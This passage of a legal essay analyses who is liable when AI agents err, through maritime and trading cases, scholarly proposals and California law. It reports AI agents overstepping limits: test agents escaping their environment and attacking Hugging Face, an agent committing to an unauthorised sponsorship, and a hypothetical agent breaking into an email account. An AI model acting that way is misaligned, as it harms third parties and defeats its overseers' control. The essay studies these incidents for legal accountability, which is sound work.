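In 2021, the UK Supreme Court decided a case that raised a problem similar to the bookshop's. The container ship *CMA CGM Libra* was leaving the Chinese port of Xiamen in May 2011 when its master left the marked channel and the ship ran aground on a shoal. An official notice to mariners had warned that the water outside the channel was shallower than the chart showed. The ship's officers had not recorded the warning on the chart they were using or in the passage plan, the written plan for the voyage.

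The shipowner asked the cargo owners to share the cost of saving the ship, as maritime law normally allows. Some refused, arguing that the shipowner had broken its contract with them. Under the Hague Rules, which govern many contracts to carry goods by sea, a carrier must exercise due diligence before and at the beginning of the voyage to make the ship seaworthy. The shipowner replied that a bad plan was a mistake in navigation, not a defect in the ship, and that it had given its officers proper instructions and systems.

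The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It held that a defective passage plan can make a ship unseaworthy, and that the carrier cannot delegate its duty of due diligence. If the officers prepared the plan carelessly, the carrier had breached its duty, however good its systems were.

An owner whose software prepared the same plan would also find it hard to avoid liability. The carrier's duty covers the preparation of the ship, no matter whom it asks to do the work. In the earlier English case of the *Muncaster Castle* (1961), a carrier was liable for the carelessness of a fitter at a reputable repair firm. By analogy, a carrier would be liable for a developer's careless update. It might escape liability for a flaw already in the software when the ship was delivered, if reasonable checks would not have found it. English courts do not usually hold a carrier responsible for its shipbuilder's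 carelessness.

The Hague Rules also treat mistakes made after departure differently, excusing the carrier for the "act, neglect, or default of the master, mariner, pilot, or the servants" in navigation. Software is none of these people, so on a literal reading the owner of an autonomous ship could lose a defence available to the owner of a crewed ship. To keep that defence, owners who want cameras to count as "sight" in Rule 5 may also want software to count as a "mariner" in the Hague Rules.

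Even if a court agreed, the defence might not help much. An officer who misjudges a crossing in mid-ocean may have been competent when the ship left port, but a program that makes the same mistake usually had the flaw on departure. The cargo owners could argue that the ship was unseaworthy from the start, and the carrier would then have to prove due diligence. Many navigation errors by software would therefore count as failures of preparation, because someone could have tested for the flaw before the ship sailed.

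The *Libra* decision concerned a contract, though. The ferry's passengers have no contract with the cargo ship's owner, and the bookshop has none with the company upstairs, so they need another legal basis for claiming compensation.

### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled on what a company knows when its software makes a contract. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017, Quoine failed to make some necessary changes to its systems, so the exchange stopped receiving outside prices and most of the offers on it disappeared. The exchange then automatically closed the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money, and bought ether for them from B2C2 at the only price available, ten bitcoins for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer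 had set that price as the default for when the program had too little market data.

Quoine's staff discovered the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, because the customers believed they were trading at something near the market price. In Singapore, as in England, a mistake by one side makes a contract void only if the other side knew about it, and a program had made B2C2's trades.

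The majority reasoned that the program was deterministic. It did what its programmer had written and had no knowledge of its own, so they looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. They asked whether he had set the price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and intending to profit from that mistake. They found that he had not, and that he had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 when market data was missing. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had breached them.

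Jonathan Mance, formerly a judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. In his view, the court should have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed any such trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so he would have let Quoine reverse the trades.

In the majority's favor, its approach provides certainty, which matters in automated markets, and Quoine had caused the problem. But the approach also benefits firms that don't watch their systems. If someone at B2C2 had been watching the screen, they would have known of the mistake, and B2C2 would probably have lost. The dissent removes this benefit by judging the firm as if a reasonable person had been watching, which is roughly what an attention duty is for.

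The majority's test is also hard to apply to agents built on language models. B2C2's programmer chose the price of ten bitcoins himself, but nobody at the property company or the developer chose to file a leak under parking. The developer trained a general model, the company told it to deal with messages, and neither had this message in mind. A court that looked for the programmer's knowledge would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the company knew nothing.

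Warnings sent to a company are easier to deal with. Many contracts provide that a notice takes effect when it reaches an agreed address, whether or not anyone reads it. If a company tells tenants to write to its AI agent, a court can treat a message that reaches the agent as notice to the company. This would not cover a warning that the agent should have found itself, such as one on a public website.

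### Objective standards for companies

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose objective standards that would not require courts to establish what anyone knew. They argue that many areas of law make liability depend on intention, so companies that use AI could escape liability because their software has none. Courts might instead presume that actors intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do, or apply a duty of reasonable care or strict liability. Ayres and Balkin call AI programs "risky agents", but the people and organisations that design, deploy and use them would have to meet the standard.

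Ayres and Balkin give defamation as one example. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel has to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The rule is meant to keep people from being frightened out of public debate. Ayres and Balkin point out that a language model cannot be frightened, so they would treat a model's false statement like a defective product and ask whether the companies that made the model had taken precautions such as installing filters.

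In the bookshop's case, a court would ask whether the company took reasonable care in choosing, testing and supervising the agent, and whether the developer took reasonable care in designing it. If neither had tested the agent on a message with an emergency in the last line, the bookshop would have a good claim. It would not matter that other property companies hadn't tested theirs. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Most tugs did not carry radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

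The bookshop's case is weaker if the agent is generally better than a clerk. Suppose that out of 1,000 urgent messages a year, a clerk would miss 20 and the agent misses five, but a clerk would have caught four of those five. A company that tested both would have been reasonable to choose the agent. If the leak was one of the four, the bookshop loses $40,000 because of a mistake no attentive clerk would have made, and a court that asks only whether the company chose its system carefully will award it nothing. Under strict liability, the bookshop would recover its loss. Ayres and Balkin list both approaches as objective standards, so calling for an objective standard does not settle whether the bookshop gets paid.

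### Liability as for an employee

If a human clerk had missed the leak, the company would have had to pay even if it had trained and supervised the clerk well and the clerk had an excellent record. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, whether or not it was at fault. Lawyers call this vicarious liability or, in the United States, *respondeat superior*. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, names Anat Lior among the scholars who have proposed something similar for AI.

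The best argument for the proposal is that a company should not escape liability by replacing a clerk with software. The bookshop was protected against the clerk's mistakes and has done nothing to lose that protection. The company also saves the clerk's wages and can insure against the agent's mistakes. Under this theory, liability depends on the individual mistake rather than the agent's average performance, so the bookshop recovers even if the agent misses fewer messages than a clerk would.

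However, an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that an AI agent owes no legal duties, so it cannot commit a tort. To hold the company vicariously liable, a court therefore has to suppose a duty that the agent doesn't have.

Companies would also find ways to avoid being treated like the agent's employer. Employers are generally not liable for the negligence of independent contractors, and a company that rents its agent as an online service could claim to have hired a contractor. An employer also escapes liability if the employee was acting outside the job, on "a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834. This defence would fail for the leak, because sorting tenants' messages was the agent's job. It might succeed if an agent broke into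 a tenant's email account to find out more about a parking dispute, and the developer would then be the only party left to sue.

### Dividing responsibility by the interaction

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to choose between such theories by looking at how the person and the system worked together. The paper distinguishes three kinds of interaction:

- In *pure tool use*, the person controls each step. The ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings applies.
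- In *collaborative planning*, the person and the system share the work. The user may set a goal and leave the method to the agent, or may carry out the system's advice. Courts would draw on the rules for independent contractors, professional malpractice and careless misstatements.
- In *autonomous drift*, the agent changes its intermediate goals or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user. Courts would draw on the rules about an employee's frolic and on strict product liability.

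The main evidence would be the log of the interaction, which a court could use to work out where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one of the paper's cases, a man asked an agent to find him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but it never asked him about a sponsorship.

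Yao sensibly classifies stages of an interaction rather than whole incidents, since an agent may follow its instructions for an hour and then drift. The framework works best when an agent goes beyond its task, as in Davos. It is less useful for the leak, where the agent stayed within its task but did it badly. The company set the goal of dealing with messages and the agent chose how, so this was collaborative planning. A log would record that the agent had opened the message and labelled it "parking", but no departure from what the company had authorised.

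The paper also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, which covers checking constraints, disclosing uncertainty, confirming facts while the agent runs, and keeping records suitable for an investigation. This standard helps the bookshop more, because a developer could reasonably design the agent to pass a message to a person when it covers two subjects and one might be urgent. If the agent had recorded some uncertainty about the label and filed the message anyway, the log could be strong evidence against the developer.

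### Placing the duty on the agent

O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents directly. They call such an agent a "legal actor", which has duties but not necessarily rights. They are writing about future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert, and they worry mainly about agents that knowingly break the law because their users tell them to. A human employee may refuse a government official's illegal order, but an agent without such duties might carry it out. They therefore argue that the law should require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government.

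O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers don't have to translate each law into code, as older scholarship often assumed. Their proposal is meant to complement liability for the people behind an agent, and they think it is most useful where that liability is weak, for example because officials have immunity. They also compare the proposal to the invention of the company as a legal person.

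A more modest approach, which O'Keefe calls the fictive approach, is to keep legal duties on people and ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. It needs no new category of legal actor and matches how people already talk when they say a chatbot infringed copyright. Britain's test for traffic infractions by self-driving cars works much the same way.

O'Keefe still prefers real duties, for four reasons. Agents may soon do things that no human could, such as copy themselves, erase their own memories or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. Nor could a jury imagine a human breaking a law written only for AI agents, because no human could break it. Real duties would also fill the gap in vicarious liability. Finally, they would make it easier for lawmakers to give agents rights later, without obliging lawmakers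 to do so.

The fictive approach works better for missed warnings than these objections suggest. A jury in the bookshop's case only has to decide whether a clerk who read that message and filed it under parking would have been careless. It doesn't matter that the agent was handling 300 other conversations, since the company decided to give it that many. A legislature could also fill the gap in vicarious liability by making a firm liable for any conduct by its AI agent that would have been negligent in an employee. O'Keefe accepts that the fictive approach could be extended in this way, but considers real duties simpler because they don't need the extra rule.

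If the law placed a duty on the agent, a court could find the agent negligent and make the company pay, but the duty would do little to prevent the leak. An agent designed to obey the law can refuse an order it recognises as illegal. But this agent failed to notice something rather than disobeying anyone, and a stronger motive to comply would not necessarily have made it better at reading.

Critics also object that an agent can't pay or be punished. It owns nothing, so a judgment against it is worthless to the bookshop. It can't go to prison, and deleting it achieves little if the developer has a copy. Companies can't go to prison either, but they have assets. Claimants can proceed directly against a ship, but a court can order its sale to raise money, and O'Keefe and colleagues add that such proceedings are really about people's rights in the property. Lawmakers could require each agent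 to carry insurance, but the insurer would pay the claims and the company would pay the premiums, and neither requires the agent to have duties.

This objection rules out making the agent solely responsible. It does not defeat the proposal, because supporters want the duty to define what counts as a wrong and to influence how developers build agents, while others remain liable. The danger is that a company would cite the agent's duty to excuse its own conduct.

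### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California already prohibits a version of that excuse. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the measure, Assembly Bill 316, on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which says that some developers had tried to use this defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from the state's labour federation and opposition from the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce.

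The law takes away a defence but does not create a new claim. The bookshop still has to prove that somebody owed it a duty, that they breached it, that the breach caused the damage, and what the damage was. The duty is the easiest of these to prove, because Californians were already responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill in the management of their property or person", and managing a building falls within those words.

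Proving that the company failed in its duty is harder. The agent's mistake is not automatically the company's negligence, so the bookshop needs evidence such as missing tests or earlier complaints about misfiled messages. The company and the developer hold most of this evidence, so the bookshop will have to get it from them during the lawsuit.

Causation depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a plumber could have reached the flat within 90 minutes, a clerk who read the message at 11 p.m. would have saved the stock, because the ceiling did not fall until 3 a.m. If the ceiling had fallen at 11.30, nobody could have saved the stock. The company might also argue that before it had an agent, messages waited until nine in the morning and tenants rang an emergency number at night, so the agent left the bookshop no worse off. That argument would be fairly strong unless the agent had told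 the tenant that the company was dealing with the matter, because the tenant might then not have rung the number.

The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Some of this comes close to the forbidden defence that the agent did it by itself, because the company may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. How much that argument helps depends on how precisely a court describes the event. It was foreseeable that the agent would sometimes misread a message, but not that it would miss this particular line. Yao reports that Lior wants courts to use the more general description. Yao accepts that this can help to establish a duty of care, but thinks it does not settle how to divide the fault between several parties.

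Suppose a jury attributes 60% of the fault to the company, 30% to the developer and 10% to the tenant, who could have phoned. California makes defendants who share the fault jointly liable for financial losses, so the bookshop could collect all $40,000 from the company. The company would then have to recover $12,000 from the developer and $4,000 from the tenant. If the developer's terms of service cap what it owes its customers, the company may get less. AB 316 doesn't change such terms, but it does prevent the company and the developer from both blaming the agent, which would leave the bookshop with nobody to sue.

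### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance provisions of its civil code, which cover interference with rights shared by a community (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

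Much of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about attention. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without the usual safeguards or proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The attorney general defines the responsibility broadly, saying that companies that develop such models must do so safely, transparently, responsibly and lawfully, like any other business.

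The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled people. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, but the California Attorney General claims that it did not follow its own internal policies. This part of the case may be easier to prove, because the court could compare what OpenAI said about its monitoring with what it did, without first deciding how closely a developer must watch its agents. According to Xinhua, the complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

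The attorney general rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This anticipates the argument that AB 316 would still allow, that the company could not have foreseen the attack, although the complaint's title page does not list AB 316 among the laws it relies on. The attorney general's approach also matches that of Ayres and Balkin, because it treats the agents' conduct as the result of a company's decisions and does not examine what the agents intended.

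*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. The first point is probably a weak defence. The tug owners in 1932 could have said the same about radios, and OpenAI could foresee a danger that every lab has identified. The newer safeguards are more relevant, because the state is asking for orders about future conduct.

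Those orders would require OpenAI to end the alleged practices and nuisance. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any related profits, and pay penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be enormous if the court counted each person who received a misleading assurance. None of these remedies would compensate Hugging Face, so the case will not decide how to divide a loss like Hugging Face's among a developer, a deployer and a victim.

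Four advocacy groups have separately sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) goes further than the state's complaint by alleging that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems. If that is true, better monitoring would not be enough. The groups argue that the companies "must be stopped".

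The state's case is at its earliest stage. Bonta was still introducing it to the public in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). As of early December, there were no reports that OpenAI had formally answered or that the court had ruled. A settlement could end the case before any judge decides how closely a developer must watch its own tests.
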